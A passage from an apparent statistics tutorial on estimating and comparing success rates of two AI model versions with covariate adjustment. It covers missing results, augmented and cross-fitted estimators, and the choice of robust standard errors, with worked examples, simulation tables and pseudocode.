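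Guo and Basse rule out such cases with a second condition, stability, which requires the fitted predictions to approach a fixed function as the sample grows. Logistic regression with a few features normally satisfies this condition. Stability can fail when the features almost perfectly separate successes from failures, because the coefficients then grow without bound. Guo and Basse's warning signs are many predictions very close to 0 or 1 and implausibly large standard errors. An evaluator could run into this problem if the prompt features include an older model's results and the new version's results nearly always match them.

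The standardised rate can be wrong when assignment depends on features. In the third row of the table, a cautious support team sends 90% of easy tickets to the new version B but only half of the hard ones. The raw success rates are 40% for A and 76% for B, a gap of 36 points when the true gap is ten. The regression reduces the gap to 12.6 points. Some error remains because the fitted model's errors for A cancel over the tickets that A received, and those tickets are no longer typical of the pool.

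If the team knows each ticket's chance of going to each version, it can fit the model with each result weighted by one over the chance of the version that ticket went to. The weighted errors then cancel over the whole pool, and the wrong model gives 60% and 70% again. If agents chose the tickets by an unrecorded hunch, neither the weights nor a better outcome model based on the recorded features can help. Randomising separately within each subject is harmless, provided a ticket's chance of going to version A is the same in every subject.

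### When results go missing

Results go missing when agent runs crash, graders skip answers or jobs hit time limits. In the last row of the table, an outage destroys half of the results on hard prompts, perhaps because those runs take longest. Among the remaining results, A's raw rate is 70% and B's is 77%, both too high because easy prompts are overrepresented.

Bang and Robins (2005) describe the natural remedy, which is to fit the outcome model to the observed results and average its predictions over all subjects, including those with missing results. This puts the missing hard prompts back into the average. As Bartlett explains, it works when missingness is unrelated to success among prompts with the same version and features. But it needs a correct outcome model. The standardised rate is protected against a wrong model only if missingness is unrelated to success among all of a version's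 prompts. This condition fails here because hard prompts are both more likely to have missing results and less likely to succeed.

*The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* recommends correcting for missing results by weighting each observed result by one over its estimated chance of being observed. In the example, counting each surviving hard result twice and each easy one once restores the original mix, so even the wrong outcome model averages to 60% and 70%. This estimate is called doubly robust because it is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the model of which results go missing is correct.

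Timeouts are usually worse, because an agent that is stuck on a task is more likely to run out of time. Suppose A attempts 100 hard prompts and solves 30, and 20 of its 70 failures are timeouts. Dropping the timeouts leaves 30 successes in 80 attempts, or 37.5%. If easy prompts are unaffected, A's standardised rate rises from 60% to about 64%. No outcome model can correct this using the recorded features, because A did better on the hard prompts that remain than on those that were dropped. Dropping timeouts would also favour whichever version gets stuck more often.

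The best solution is to have no missing results. If users would also give up after the time limit, the evaluator should record a timeout as a failure. If an outage caused a missing result, the evaluator can run the task again with the same version.

### Adding back the average error

An evaluator who wants to use a probit model, a penalty or a random forest can correct the standardised rate directly. Take any fixed prediction rule h, however bad. Version A's population rate is the average prediction plus the average error:

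μ(A) = E{h(X, A)} + E{Y^A − h(X, A)}

The evaluator can compute the first average over the whole pool, because the predictions need only the features. The errors are visible only on A's prompts, but these are a random sample of the pool, so their average error estimates the average error overall. This gives the augmented estimator, where n_A is the number of prompts that A answered:

μ̂_aug(A) = (1/n) Σ h(X_i, A) + (1/n_A) Σ {Y_i − h(X_i, A)}

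The first sum runs over all n prompts and the second only over A's. If the rule's predictions are five points too high on average, the second term subtracts about five points. Under a canonical link, the errors on A's prompts sum to zero, so the second term vanishes and the augmented estimator equals the standardised rate. Bartlett uses this equality to prove the main result a second way, and Ye and colleagues base their variance formula on it. Statisticians also call the augmented estimator augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW.

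The formula works without any regression. In the 400-prompt example, suppose the evaluator knows only that an older model solves 80% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, and uses these figures as predictions for both new versions. The predictions average 60% over the pool and 62% over A's prompts, because A got more of the easy ones. A's raw rate is 63%, so the predictions are one point too low on average for its prompts, and its augmented rate is 60% + 1%, or 61%. For B's prompts, the predictions average 58% and the raw rate is 68%, so its augmented rate is 60% + 10%, or 70%. The gap between the augmented rates is nine points. The separate regressions gave ten and the raw rates give five, so the augmented gap is much closer to the regression result, even though the predictions were far off for both versions.

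Guo and Basse describe the same correction as subtracting a model's estimated bias from each of its predictions. As a cosmetic drawback, they point out that the corrected predictions may fall outside the outcome's possible range. For example, if the estimated bias is minus three points, a prediction of 98% becomes 101%.

The correction relies on A's observed prompts being typical of the pool. If assignment depended on difficulty, or if results on hard prompts were missing, the average error on the observed prompts would be a poor estimate of the average error on the rest. The errors would then need the same weights as before.

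### Cross-fitting

The argument for the augmented estimator relies on the prediction rule being fixed in advance. A flexible learner trained on A's results violates this assumption, and its errors on A's prompts are too small. In the extreme case, the memorising learner makes no errors on these prompts, so the correction is zero and the augmented rate stays at 80%.

Cross-fitting solves this by never measuring an error on a prompt that the learner has trained on. For version A, it works as follows:

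1. Divide the pool at random into, say, five parts, each with the same share of A's prompts.
2. Set one part aside and train the learner on A's results in the other four.
3. Predict A's success on every prompt in the part set aside, including those that B answered.
4. Repeat until every prompt has a prediction.
5. Put these predictions into the formula for the augmented estimator.

None of the results in the part set aside influenced the learner, so it is a fixed rule for that part. A's prompts there are a random sample of the part, so their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error across the whole part. The memorising learner now predicts 100% for every prompt, because none of the prompts it must predict were in its training data. Its average error on A's prompts is 60% − 100%, or −40 points, and adding this to the prediction returns the augmented rate to 60%. The evaluator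 therefore gets roughly the raw rate with a useless learner, while a good learner removes some of the noise.

The parts set aside can be as small as a single prompt. Guo and Basse mention a method of this kind by Wu and Gagnon-Bartsch (2018), which works with any regression model and is exactly unbiased under random assignment, but does not provide a confidence interval. Intervals are available when the parts are larger. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* cites work on "double" machine learning among the research that lets analysts use flexible learners and still get valid tests and intervals.

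Cross-fitting is probably unnecessary for a few hundred prompts and a few features such as subject, length and an older model's result. An unpenalised logistic regression for each version already has the guarantee, which anyone can check by comparing the regression's average prediction on that version's own prompts with the version's raw rate. Cross-fitting becomes worthwhile when the features are rich, such as hundreds of numbers encoding each prompt's text, and the pool is large enough for a learner to find patterns in them.

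## Why must the confidence interval treat the prompts as sampled?

An estimate can converge to the right number and still have a confidence interval that is too narrow. In the 400-prompt example, version A's standardised rate is 60%, and the usual regression formula gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. That formula includes the random variation in A's results but not the variation from sampling the prompts. Including both raises the standard error to about 3.1 points.

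Suppose the 400 prompts are a random sample from a population that is half easy and half hard, and the true success rates equal the observed ones: 90% and 30% for A, 90% and 50% for B. A team that repeated the experiment with 400 new prompts would rarely get exactly 200 easy ones, because the number of easy prompts has a standard deviation of 10. In a pool with 210 easy prompts, A's expected success rate is 0.525 × 90% + 0.475 × 30%, or 61.5%. Standardisation corrects for a difference in mix between the two versions, but not between the pool and the population, because the team knows the population only through the pool.

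### Two parts of the error

The error in A's standardised rate has two parts:

μ̂(A) − μ(A) = (1/n) Σ {h(X_i, A, β̂) − h(X_i, A, β)} + {(1/n) Σ h(X_i, A, β) − μ(A)}

Here β stands for the true coefficients, so the formula assumes for now that the outcome model is correct. The first part is the error from predicting with fitted coefficients instead of true ones. The second part is the gap between the population rate and Qu and Luo's target, the average prediction over the pool using the true coefficients.

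Now hold the features and the assignment fixed. The second part becomes a constant, and the first part still averages roughly zero whatever that constant is. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

Var{μ̂(A)} ≈ G Var(β̂) Gᵀ + Var{h(X, A)} / n

Qu and Luo proposed the first term as the variance of the standardised rate. It comes from the delta method, which treats a curved function as a straight line close to the estimate. G holds the slopes of that line, which show how much the average prediction moves when each coefficient moves slightly:

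G = (1/n) Σ ∂h(X_i, A, β̂) / ∂βᵀ

In the example, suppose A answers 100 easy and 100 hard prompts and has its own logistic regression. The arithmetic is simplest if the two coefficients are the log odds of success on easy prompts and on hard ones. Log odds estimated from m answers, each with success chance p, have a variance of about 1 / {m p(1 − p)}. This is 1/9 for the easy prompts and 1/21 for the hard ones. A small change in the log odds moves the prediction by p(1 − p) times as much, and each kind makes up half the pool, so the slopes are 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 and 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105. The first term is then

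0.045² / 9 + 0.105² / 21 = 0.000225 + 0.000525 = 0.00075

and its square root is 0.0274. This is A's feature-fixed standard error, the one that treats the mix of prompts as a constant.

The second term is the variance of the predictions divided by 400. The predictions are 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away from the average, so their variance is 0.09 and the second term is 0.000225. The total is 0.000975, and the standard error rises to 0.0312. The same calculation for version B, and for the difference between the versions, gives the other rows of this table.

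| Estimate | Feature-fixed standard error | Population standard error | Coverage of the feature-fixed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of A | 0.0274 | 0.0312 | 91.4% |
| Rate of B | 0.0292 | 0.0308 | 93.6% |
| B minus A | 0.0400 | 0.0403 | 94.8% |

The feature-fixed interval for A misses the population rate in almost 9% of repetitions, instead of the intended 5%. The difference between the versions is nearly unaffected, for reasons given below.

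Bartlett proposed a correction that an evaluator can compute in one line. It adds an estimate of the second term to Qu and Luo's variance:

(1/n²) Σ {h(X_i, A, β̂) − μ̂(A)}²

The corrected standard error is still smaller than the 0.0346 for A's raw rate, because the standardised rate uses all 400 prompts, rather than only A's 200, to estimate the mix of easy and hard prompts.

### A larger pool does not help

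Both terms are proportional to 1/n, so a larger pool doesn't change their ratio. With 40,000 prompts, A's standard error is 0.00274 if the features are treated as fixed and 0.00312 if the prompts are treated as sampled, and the feature-fixed interval still covers the population rate only 91% of the time.

Bartlett points out that the shortfall in coverage grows as the features predict success better. Let R² be the share of the variation in a version's results that the features explain. For success-or-failure results and an even split, if the outcome model is correct, the first term is 2(1 − R²)μ(1 − μ)/n and the second is R²μ(1 − μ)/n, so coverage depends only on R².

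| Variation explained by the features (R²) | Feature-fixed standard error as a share of the correct one | Coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 94% |
| 25% | 93% | 93% |
| 50% | 82% | 89% |
| 75% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 43% | 60% |

In the example, difficulty explains 37.5% of the variation in A's results. Doctors seldom have features that explain much more than that, but an evaluator might. If the new version is a small update and the evaluator knows which prompts the old version solved, the old results could explain most of the variation. The first term would then be tiny, so the feature-fixed interval would be very narrow and would miss the population rate far more than 5% of the time.

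### Why regression software leaves the term out

Regression software treats features as constants by default, which is reasonable when estimating coefficients. Suppose a team wants to know A's success rate on hard prompts. The number of hard prompts in the pool determines how precisely the team can estimate this rate, but it is no evidence of whether the rate is 30% or 50%. Statisticians call the features ancillary here because their distribution carries no information about the coefficients. The team may as well compute its error bar for the number of hard prompts it had.

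This argument fails for the standardised rate because, as Bartlett explains, the rate depends on the distribution of the features as well as on the coefficients. A's 60% combines its success rates of 90% on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones with the share of prompts that are easy, which is one half. The pool gives only an estimate of that share.

According to Bartlett, Qu and Luo themselves noted that their variance was unsuitable when the features vary from one sample to the next. It is correct for their own target, but it is a mistake to use it for a claim about the population.

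The same problem can affect an ordinary regression coefficient. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) discusses a linear regression in which the analyst subtracts the sample average from each feature, then includes interactions between treatment and features. The treatment coefficient then equals the standardised difference, but its usual robust standard error ignores the uncertainty in the estimated averages. That standard error therefore does not work for a population from which the subjects are only a sample.

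An evaluator can easily get the wrong error bar from standard software. openpharma's *Introduction to estimating a marginal estimand with beeca*, a guide to an R package for trial analysis, runs several programs on the same dataset, and they all estimate a difference of −0.0684. The R packages margins and marginaleffects and a SAS macro give the feature-fixed standard error, 0.0607, while the RobinCar package gives the population standard error, 0.0609. beeca offers both, and the user chooses by naming a method. The choice hardly matters in this dataset, but the output doesn't warn users when it matters in others.

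The feature-fixed variance is right for the population rate when the pool is built to have the same mix of features as the population. If a team knows from its logs that exactly half of all prompts are easy, and deliberately samples 200 easy and 200 hard ones, every repetition of the experiment has the population's mix, so A's standard error is 0.0274. This works only for the features that the team controlled. If the outcome model also uses prompt length, and length still varies from one pool to the next, the predictions vary with it and the variance again includes part of the second term.

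### What the simple correction assumes

Bartlett's addition requires a correct mean model, meaning the outcome model must predict the right average outcome for every combination of version and features. The rest of the model may be wrong. In a Poisson regression, for example, the counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution.

If the mean model is wrong, the two parts of the error can be correlated, and the variance gains a third term, twice their covariance. For example, the single logistic regression from the previous section predicts 87.3% for A on easy prompts when the true rate is 90%. If a new pool happens to contain extra easy prompts, the average prediction rises because easy prompts have higher predictions. The fitted model also shifts upwards, because more of the data now comes from prompts whose success rate it underestimated. Both errors are in the same direction, so their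 covariance is positive and adding only the two variances gives too small a total.

For B, the model's predicted success rates are too high on easy prompts, so the two errors partly offset each other. In large pools with the same proportions as the example, simple addition gives a standard error of 0.0307 for A instead of the correct 0.0313, and 0.0313 for B instead of the correct 0.0309. Errors of 2% are harmless, but they are not guaranteed to stay that small. Some variance formulas, including that of Ye and colleagues, are valid even when the model is wrong. The next section compares them.

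### Testing the correction

Bartlett tested the two intervals in the four-scenario simulation of medical events mentioned earlier. Each patient had a single yes-or-no feature and an equal chance of receiving either treatment. In the first two scenarios the feature multiplied the expected number of events by e³, or about 20, a deliberately strong effect. A quarter of the patients left the trial early at random times.

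The outcome model was correct in the first scenario. In the second, it had the right averages but the wrong distribution around them. In the third and fourth, it did not account for the feature's effect depending on the treatment. The first three scenarios used negative binomial regression with its usual logarithmic link, which is not canonical. The fourth used Poisson regression, for which the logarithmic link is canonical. The results below are for the average outcome under one of the treatments.

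| | Correct model | Wrong distribution | Wrong averages, negative binomial | Wrong averages, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the standardised average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Variance of the raw average divided by that of the standardised one | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| Coverage, feature-fixed interval | 89.6% | 89.2% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Coverage, corrected interval | 94.4% | 94.2% | 88.9% | 95.1% |

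With correct averages, the correction raised coverage from about 89% to about 94%, close to the nominal 95%. The corrected interval was wider than the one that treats the features as fixed, but the standardised average was still clearly more precise than the raw average, which had 28% more variance.

The third scenario confirms the earlier warning about non-canonical links. The standardised average was 0.18 events, or about 6%, above the true average of 2.80. A wider interval helped only partly, because it was centred on the wrong number. The augmented estimator used the same wrong model but had no bias, and its interval covered the truth in 94.7% of trials.

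In the fourth scenario, the simple correction worked even though the mean model was wrong. Bartlett remarks that theory does not appear to imply this result, so an evaluator shouldn't count on it in other cases.

Bartlett then applied the correction to the asthma trial, whose published analysis had used Qu and Luo's intervals. For the yearly exacerbation rate on placebo, the feature-fixed interval was 1.245–1.722 and the corrected interval was 1.240–1.729. If the corrected interval is right, the original covers the population rate about 94.4% of the time, so it did not mislead readers of the trial report. For patients who took the drug every eight weeks, the interval changed from 0.456–1.107 to 0.455–1.109.

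Bartlett attributes the small correction in the trial to its features, which predicted the outcome much less strongly than the simulation's feature did. For the eight-week group there is probably a second reason. Both standardised intervals were about twice as wide as the raw one on a log scale, so uncertainty in the coefficients outweighed everything else. Together, the trial and the simulation show that the correction can be trivial with moderate features and large with strong ones. The extra term takes a moment to compute, so an evaluator can include it without guessing which case applies.

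### Why comparisons usually suffer less

The two versions share a pool, so a pool with too many easy prompts raises both rates. If the pool has 210 easy prompts instead of 200, A's expected rate is 1.5 points too high and B's is 1 point too high. Subtracting one rate from the other removes most of this error, leaving the difference off by only half a point.

The second term for the difference is therefore the variance of the predicted gap between the versions:

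Var{h(X, B) − h(X, A)} / n

In the example, the gap is 0 on easy prompts and 0.2 on hard ones, so its variance across prompts is 0.01. Dividing by 400 gives 0.000025, which is small compared with the 0.0016 from the coefficients. This term would be zero if B led by the same number of points on every prompt.

*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* describes how this distinction entered trial practice. In 2011, Ge and colleagues published a widely used method that computes the variance of the difference with the features held fixed. Liu and Xi later added a term for the chance variation in the features and replaced the standard variance of the coefficients with a robust one.

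A logistic regression without interactions gives B the same advantage in log odds on every prompt, but the extra term is still generally not zero. The single regression in the previous section predicts a lead for B of 5.4 points on easy prompts and 14.6 on hard ones. The term is exactly zero if the versions are equally good or the features don't matter. Otherwise it is zero only by coincidence, for instance if A's success rates on easy and hard prompts are 50% and 30% and B's are 70% and 50%, so that B leads by 20 points on both. When the term isn't zero, it is usually small. Kiefer, Woud and colleagues, in *Average treatment effects on binary outcomes with stochastic covariates*, found by simulation that standard errors that treat the features as fixed were reliable for yes-or-no outcomes when the treatment did not interact with the features. With an interaction, methods that treated the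 features as sampled did better.

*Covariate Adjustment for Linear Models* (2024), a tutorial from the American Statistical Association's Covariate Adjustment Working Group, simulates trials with a strong interaction. The outcome is 1 + a + x + ax plus noise with variance 1, where a is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and x is a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The treatment's effect on a patient is 1 + x, so it helps some patients a great deal and harms others. Each trial has 200 patients. In theory, the variance of the estimated average effect is about 4/200 = 0.020 from the coefficients plus 1/200 = 0.005 from the average of x in the sample.

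Over 1,000 simulated trials, the estimated effect had a variance of 0.0275. The ordinary formula, which treats the features as fixed, gave 0.0202 on average, so its standard errors were about 14% too small. The popular "sandwich" formula gave 0.0206, because it allows for unequal noise when estimating the variance of the coefficients but still leaves out the variation in the features. A formula that included both sources of variance gave 0.0250, in line with theory.

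AI updates can have effects of this kind, because training that improves one skill sometimes damages another. Suppose 400 prompts are drawn from a population that is half coding and half translation. Version A solves 30% of coding prompts and 90% of translation prompts, and version B does the reverse. Both have a population rate of 60%, so neither is better overall. If the sample contains 210 coding prompts instead of 200, B's expected rate rises by 1.5 points and A's falls by 1.5. These errors add instead of cancelling, so the difference is off by three points.

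The feature-fixed standard error of the difference is 0.0387 in this case, and the correct one is 0.0490. If the two versions were equally good overall, a test based on the feature-fixed interval would still find a difference about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. An evaluator who expects an update to help on some subjects and hurt on others should treat the prompts as sampled when computing the interval for the difference, just as for the separate rates.

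### A variance for each target

The same reasoning, based on the law of total variance, gives the right variance for all three targets from the first section. Under this law, the variance of an estimate is its average variance with another quantity held fixed, plus the variance of its expected value as that quantity changes.

Hold the features fixed. The expected value of the standardised rate is then Qu and Luo's target, which varies between pools with variance Var(h)/n. Now hold the actual prompts fixed, with all their hidden traps. The expected value is then the pool rate, at least approximately. If x is a prompt's own chance of success, written p_i^z earlier, the pool rate varies between pools with variance Var(x)/n. The population variance can therefore be written in two ways:

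population variance = feature-fixed variance + Var(h)/n

population variance = pool-rate variance + Var(x)/n

The prediction h is the average of x among all prompts with the same features, so

Var(x) = Var(h) + Var(x − h)

The last term comes from differences between prompts that the features don't capture. Because of it, Var(x) is at least as large as Var(h), and the pool-rate variance is the smallest of the three. The feature-fixed variance lies in between, so its interval can be too narrow for the population rate and too wide for the pool rate in the same experiment. The same formulas hold for the difference between two versions, with B's value minus A's in place of x and h.

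The next table gives A's standard error for each target in the 400-prompt example, under three assumptions about the prompts. In the first column, every easy prompt has a 90% chance of success and every hard one has a 30% chance. In the second, half the prompts of each kind contain a hidden trap, which lowers the chance of success from 100% to 80% on easy prompts and from 60% to 0% on hard ones. In the third, A always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so every chance is either 0% or 100%.

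| Target | No hidden differences | Hidden traps | A never varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population rate | 0.0312 | 0.0312 | 0.0312 |
| Qu and Luo's target | 0.0274 | 0.0274 | 0.0274 |
| Pool rate | 0.0274 | 0.0250 | 0.0194 |

If A never varies, the only uncertainty about the pool rate is how A would have done on B's prompts. The feature-fixed interval would then contain the pool rate in more than 99% of repetitions, and it could be almost a third narrower.

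But the team can't tell which column it is in. With one run per prompt, a success on an easy prompt looks the same whether A's chance was 80% or 100%, and all three columns produce the same pattern of results. The team would need repeated runs on the same prompts to estimate Var(x). Without them, the feature-fixed interval is the practical choice for a claim about the pool, because in a large sample with a correct outcome model, it is never too narrow for that target. This is a better reason to use it than an interest in Qu and Luo's target. A crossed design, covered in a later section, removes the uncertainty about unanswered prompts.

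### Choosing the target before the variance

Medical statisticians disagree about how firmly to insist on the population variance. Pitkin, Berk and colleagues (2013), in *Improved Precision in Estimating Average Treatment Effects*, argue that it is rarely reasonable to treat features as fixed in trials, because nobody expects future patients to have the same individual characteristics as those who took part. They consider the population effect the more logical target whenever a conclusion should extend beyond the sample. They accept the extra uncertainty this adds through what they call "sample selection error", the gap between the effect in the population and the effect in the sample.

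Magirr, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the variance of covariate-adjusted estimators of average treatment effects*, are more permissive. They argue that it makes no sense to ask which variance formula is best before stating precisely what the estimate is meant to measure. They also point out that trial patients are usually a convenience sample of people who happened to be near a participating hospital and agreed to take part. No single set of statistical assumptions describes how they came to be in the trial. The researchers conclude that a range of targets may be acceptable, each with its own variance.

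The guide to openpharma's software explains that the same averaged predictions estimate the effect in the population, the effect given the observed features and the effect in the sample, so the choice of target changes only the error bar. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) agrees that no target is universally correct and recommends that researchers state theirs in advance. It also warns that when a simulation measures every method against the population effect, a formula designed for fixed features can look faulty simply because it was designed for a different target.

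Magirr and colleagues are right about the order of the decisions, and their point about convenience samples applies to most benchmarks. But neither point justifies a feature-fixed interval for a claim about future users. If the prompts are unrepresentative, the estimate has an additional error that neither interval includes, and choosing the narrower interval overstates the precision even more. A team with a hand-picked pool would do better to limit its claim to the prompts in that pool. A team that samples from its own traffic and wants to know how a version will do next month needs the population variance.

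The choice of interval can decide whether a version is released. Suppose a company allows a version to ship only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 54%. In the 400-prompt example, A's feature-fixed interval starts at 54.6% and its population interval starts at 53.9%, so A meets the rule only with the feature-fixed interval. A team that picks its formula after seeing both numbers is in effect deciding whether A passes.

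## Which standard error can be trusted, and with how few prompts?

Bartlett's one-line correction assumes that the outcome model predicts the right averages, and evaluators rarely know whether theirs does. A standard error that stays valid when the outcome model is wrong takes only a few more lines. Ye and colleagues published explicit formulas for one in 2023, because trial statisticians lacked a single robust formula that covered differences, ratios and odds ratios. It works well with a few hundred prompts and a handful of features. Its error bars are too narrow when the pool is smaller, failures are rare or there are many features, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose fixes.

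### One number per prompt

The robust formula follows from the augmented estimator. Write π_A for the chance that a prompt goes to version A, and h for the predictions on which the outcome model settles in a large pool. Prompt i's contribution to the error in A's standardised rate is

D_i(A) = {1(Z_i = A) / π_A} × {Y_i − h(X_i, A)} + h(X_i, A) − μ(A)

Statisticians call this quantity the influence function. Every prompt contributes its prediction. A prompt that A answered also contributes its prediction error, which is doubled when the prompts are split evenly, to make up for the unobserved errors on B's prompts.

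In a large pool, the error in A's rate is almost exactly the average of the n values of D_i(A). The prompts are independent draws, so the variance of that average is the variance of a single D_i(A) divided by n. This holds even if the predictions are incorrect, provided A's errors average zero, which the canonical link ensures.

Ye and colleagues expand the variance of D_i(A) into three terms:

V_A = Var{Y^A − h(X, A)} / π_A + 2 Cov{Y^A, h(X, A)} − Var{h(X, A)}

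A's squared standard error is V_A / n. The first term of V_A measures how widely A's results scatter around their predictions, and dividing by π_A accounts for A having answered only some of the prompts. The other two terms measure the variation due to which prompts happened to be in the pool. If the prediction model is correct, they add up to Var(h), which is Bartlett's extra term. If it is wrong, they also include twice the covariance between its errors and its predictions, which simple addition leaves out.

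The two rates share a pool, so their errors are related. Their covariance is C / n, where

C = Cov{Y^A, h(X, B)} + Cov{Y^B, h(X, A)} − Cov{h(X, A), h(X, B)}

V_A, V_B and C are enough for all the usual comparisons. In the table, o_A = μ(A){1 − μ(A)} and o_B = μ(B){1 − μ(B)}.

| Comparison | Variance, multiplied by n |
|---|---|
| Difference, μ(B) − μ(A) | V_A + V_B − 2C |
| Logarithm of the ratio μ(B) / μ(A) | V_A / μ(A)² + V_B / μ(B)² − 2C / {μ(A) μ(B)} |
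| Logarithm of the odds ratio | V_A / o_A² + V_B / o_B² − 2C / (o_A o_B) |

The last two rows use logarithms because the normal approximation usually works better on that scale. The evaluator computes the interval for the logarithm and then converts both ends back.

In the 400-prompt example with a separate regression for each version, V_A is 0.30 + 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.39, V_B is 0.38 and C is 0.06. The difference has a standard error of √(0.65 / 400), or 4.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval around B's ten-point lead runs from 2.1 to 17.9 points. The ratio of the success rates is 1.17, with an interval of 1.03 to 1.32, and the odds ratio is 1.56, with an interval of 1.09 to 2.2.

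The whole calculation looks like this:

```
for z in (A, B):
    own[z]  = the prompts that version z answered
    model   = logistic regression of Y on X, fitted to own[z]
    h[z]    = the model's predictions for all n prompts
    rate[z] = mean(h[z])
    V[z]    = var(Y - h[z]) on own[z] / share[z]
              + 2 * cov(Y, h[z]) on own[z]
              - var(h[z]) on all prompts
C = cov(Y, h[B]) on own[A] + cov(Y, h[A]) on own[B]
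    - cov(h[A], h[B]) on all prompts

SE of rate[z]           = sqrt(V[z] / n)
SE of rate[B] - rate[A] = sqrt((V[A] + V[B] - 2*C) / n)
```

The formula also works for a single regression fitted to both versions, for Poisson regression on counts, and for a split that fixes how many prompts each version gets. Ye and colleagues implemented it in the R package RobinCar. The newer RobinCar2, which reached version 0.2.2 in 2026, also includes it.

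### The older formula and its two faults

Before 2023, many trial statisticians used the formula that Ge and colleagues published in 2011. It has the same form as Qu and Luo's variance for a single rate:

Var{μ̂(B) − μ̂(A)} ≈ g Var(β̂) gᵀ

Here g holds the slopes for the difference between the rates, and Var(β̂) is the covariance matrix that logistic regression software reports. Ye and colleagues identify two faults in this formula. The covariance matrix assumes that the logistic model is correct, so it can be wrong when that assumption fails. The formula also leaves out the sampling term discussed in the previous section.

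Ye and colleagues compared the two formulas in simulated trials with one normally distributed feature. In one scenario, the logistic model was correct and the true difference in success rates was 52 points. In the other, described earlier, the model missed a curve and a difference in slope. Each row of the table summarises 10,000 simulated trials.

| Outcome model | Patients | True spread of the estimate | Robust standard error | Its coverage | Ge's standard error | Its coverage |
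|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 0.0464 | 0.0464 | 94.4% | 0.0415 | 91.3% |
| Correct | 500 | 0.0295 | 0.0294 | 94.7% | 0.0264 | 91.9% |
| Wrong | 200 | 0.0457 | 0.0458 | 94.6% | 0.0404 | 91.1% |
| Wrong | 500 | 0.0289 | 0.0290 | 94.9% | 0.0257 | 91.8% |

The robust standard error matches the true spread almost exactly. Ge's standard error is about 11% too small even when the model is correct, so the missing sampling term must be the main cause. In another simulation with three treatments, the robust intervals for differences, ratios and odds ratios covered the true value in 94.2% to 95.0% of trials.

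*Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* questions how far this comparison applies to real trials, because the simulated treatment had an unusually large effect. In the scenario with the correct model, the treatment multiplied the odds of success by e^5, or about 148. In a more realistic simulation by Liu and Xi, nine variance formulas gave much more similar results, although the delta-method formulas still tended to produce intervals that were too narrow. The FDA cited Ge's method in its 2021 draft guidance but not in the final version.

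The odds of success for two versions of a model seldom differ by a factor of 148, so Ge's formula would often introduce little error into the standard error of their difference. It would introduce more into the standard error of each version's own rate, because the sampling term doesn't cancel there. An evaluator who reports both rates as well as the difference has no reason to use it.

### Formulas that agree only in large pools

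There are three common ways to compute the robust variance. The plug-in formula takes the sample variance of the D_i values, computed from fitted predictions and an estimated rate. Ye's expanded formula estimates the same variance but uses the prompts of both versions for some of its terms. The stacked sandwich formula accounts for how each result affects the final rate through the fitted coefficients.

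In their paper on score tests, Zhang and colleagues proved that the three estimators converge to the same variance even when the model is wrong. In simulated trials of 80 and 326 patients, however, the plug-in formula gave the most false positives. Ye's formula did about as well as the stacked sandwich or slightly better with one feature, but the stacked sandwich did best with more features, probably because it allows for uncertainty in the coefficients.

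The differences were small with few features. In one of the 326-patient trials, a test with a 2.5% target had a false positive rate below 2.6% with up to two features, whichever formula it used. But as the number of features rose to as many as ten, false positives clearly increased for every method, even with 500 or 1,000 patients.

The proposed score test gives a slightly wider interval. It divides the usual half-width by √(1 − 3.84/n), which adds 4% to the width with 50 prompts and 1% with 200. The interval loses little precision, but the extra width is not enough to make up for a standard error that is 20% too small.

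They also applied it to a trial of treatment for opioid dependence with 367 usable patients. Adjusting for maintenance dose alone gave a 95% interval for the difference of −0.3 to 19.9 points. Adding a urine test taken before treatment and switching to the score method gave an interval of 1.9 to 19.4. The score interval is always wider than the ordinary one from the same fit, so the urine test must be the reason the second interval excludes zero.

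### When almost every prompt succeeds

Suppose two versions each solve 97.5% of prompts. In a pool of 250, each version will fail about six, too few to show much about what makes a prompt hard. A regression with eight coefficients will partly fit chance features of those six failures. Its errors on the prompts used for fitting will then be too small, and every formula that uses those errors will understate the variance.

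*Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* (2026) measures the problem in two simulated settings. One has 250 patients and an event rate of 2.5% without treatment, and the other has 50 patients and a rate of 25%. Each outcome model has six features and the correct form. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials that found a difference when none existed, which should be 5%.

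| Method | 250 patients, 2.5% events | 50 patients, 25% events |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Plug-in formula | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| Ye's formula (RobinCar2) | 11.8% | 17.2% |
| Leave-one-out formula | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Bootstrap | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The paper proposes the leave-one-out formula for the standard error and leaves the estimate itself unchanged. For each prompt i, the evaluator refits the regression without that prompt, uses the new fit to predict it, and computes D_i(B) − D_i(A) from those predictions. The evaluator then adds up the squares of these differences and divides by n². No prompt influences its own prediction, so the errors are no longer artificially small. With a few hundred prompts and an ordinary logistic regression, the refitting takes little time, and the answer is the same on every run.

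In the larger trials, Ye's formula did better when there were more events. When the treatment raised the event rate by 15 points, the formula's intervals contained the true value in 93.7% of trials with 250 patients, but in only 87.8% of trials with 50.

The simulations also show that adjustment can fail to improve precision when failures are this rare. With 250 patients and no treatment effect, the adjusted difference had a true standard error of 0.0207, slightly larger than the 0.0201 for the raw difference, even though the model had the right features and form. But when treatment raised the event rate by 15 points, the raw difference had 22% more variance than the adjusted one. A team with six failures in its whole pool should probably report raw rates and look for harder prompts.

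### When a feature predicts the result perfectly

Logistic regression coefficients can grow without bound when the features separate successes from failures, a problem called separation. This can happen, for example, if the older model's result is one of the features and the new version solves all twelve prompts that the older model solved.

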